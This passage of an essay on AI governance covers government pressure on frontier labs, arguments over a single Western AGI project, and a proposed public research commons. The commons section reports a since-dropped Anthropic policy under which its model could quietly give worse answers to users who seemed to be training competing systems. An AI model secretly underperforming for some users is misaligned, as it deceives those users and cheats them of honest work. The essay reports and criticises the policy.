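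Events have supported parts of this. The government has treated frontier models as a security matter, and in June it cut off access to two of Anthropic's. According to Outlook Business, it also delayed the worldwide release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, Fortune (2026) reports. But Trump has said he won't nationalise them, and so far the government has got much of what it wanted through export rules and contracts. Kalash would call that gradual nationalisation. The important difference from Aschenbrenner's project is that the companies still choose what to build and can go to court.

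The strongest argument for a single project is that it would make AI development easier to slow down. A single American developer would have no domestic rivals to race, and the government could impose a pause without persuading several boards. The government could also focus its best security on one set of model weights. Forethought examined the idea in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) and was not convinced. It argued that a merger would end racing among Western companies but might push China to race harder. The effect on security was also uncertain, because a national project would be a more tempting target. Forethought was more confident that a single project would concentrate power.

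In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons because it was a separate company with other customers. In a government project, the people who wanted those limits would have been employees, and their superiors could have overruled them. Having several labs did little to restrain the Pentagon, however, because it could turn to OpenAI. Still, separate labs employ people outside the government who understand the technology well enough to challenge officials' claims about it, and a single project would leave far fewer such people.

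### A research commons

Public money could also pay for an alternative to the labs. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share state-of-the-art models and a large supply of compute, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He objects that researchers can now reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which the company's model could quietly give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that the company thought it had the right to make that decision.

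Konwinski bases his idea of a commons on the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while every new frontier model needs an enormous amount of compute. He admits that a commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook.

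A commons would not take over any of the five decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic. It could make some of them easier to challenge, because regulators and directors could consult experts who don't depend on the labs for access. It would also give researchers somewhere else to work. If it published its best models, though, it could no longer control who used them, and some users might be dangerous.

Whether public ownership would change who decides would depend largely on who paid. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, for example, is a public programme for AI in science that relies on company money. The Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD are putting in more than $1 billion, while the expected new federal contribution is $100 million. A commons with that mix of funding would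 depend on the same companies whose control of frontier AI it was meant to reduce.
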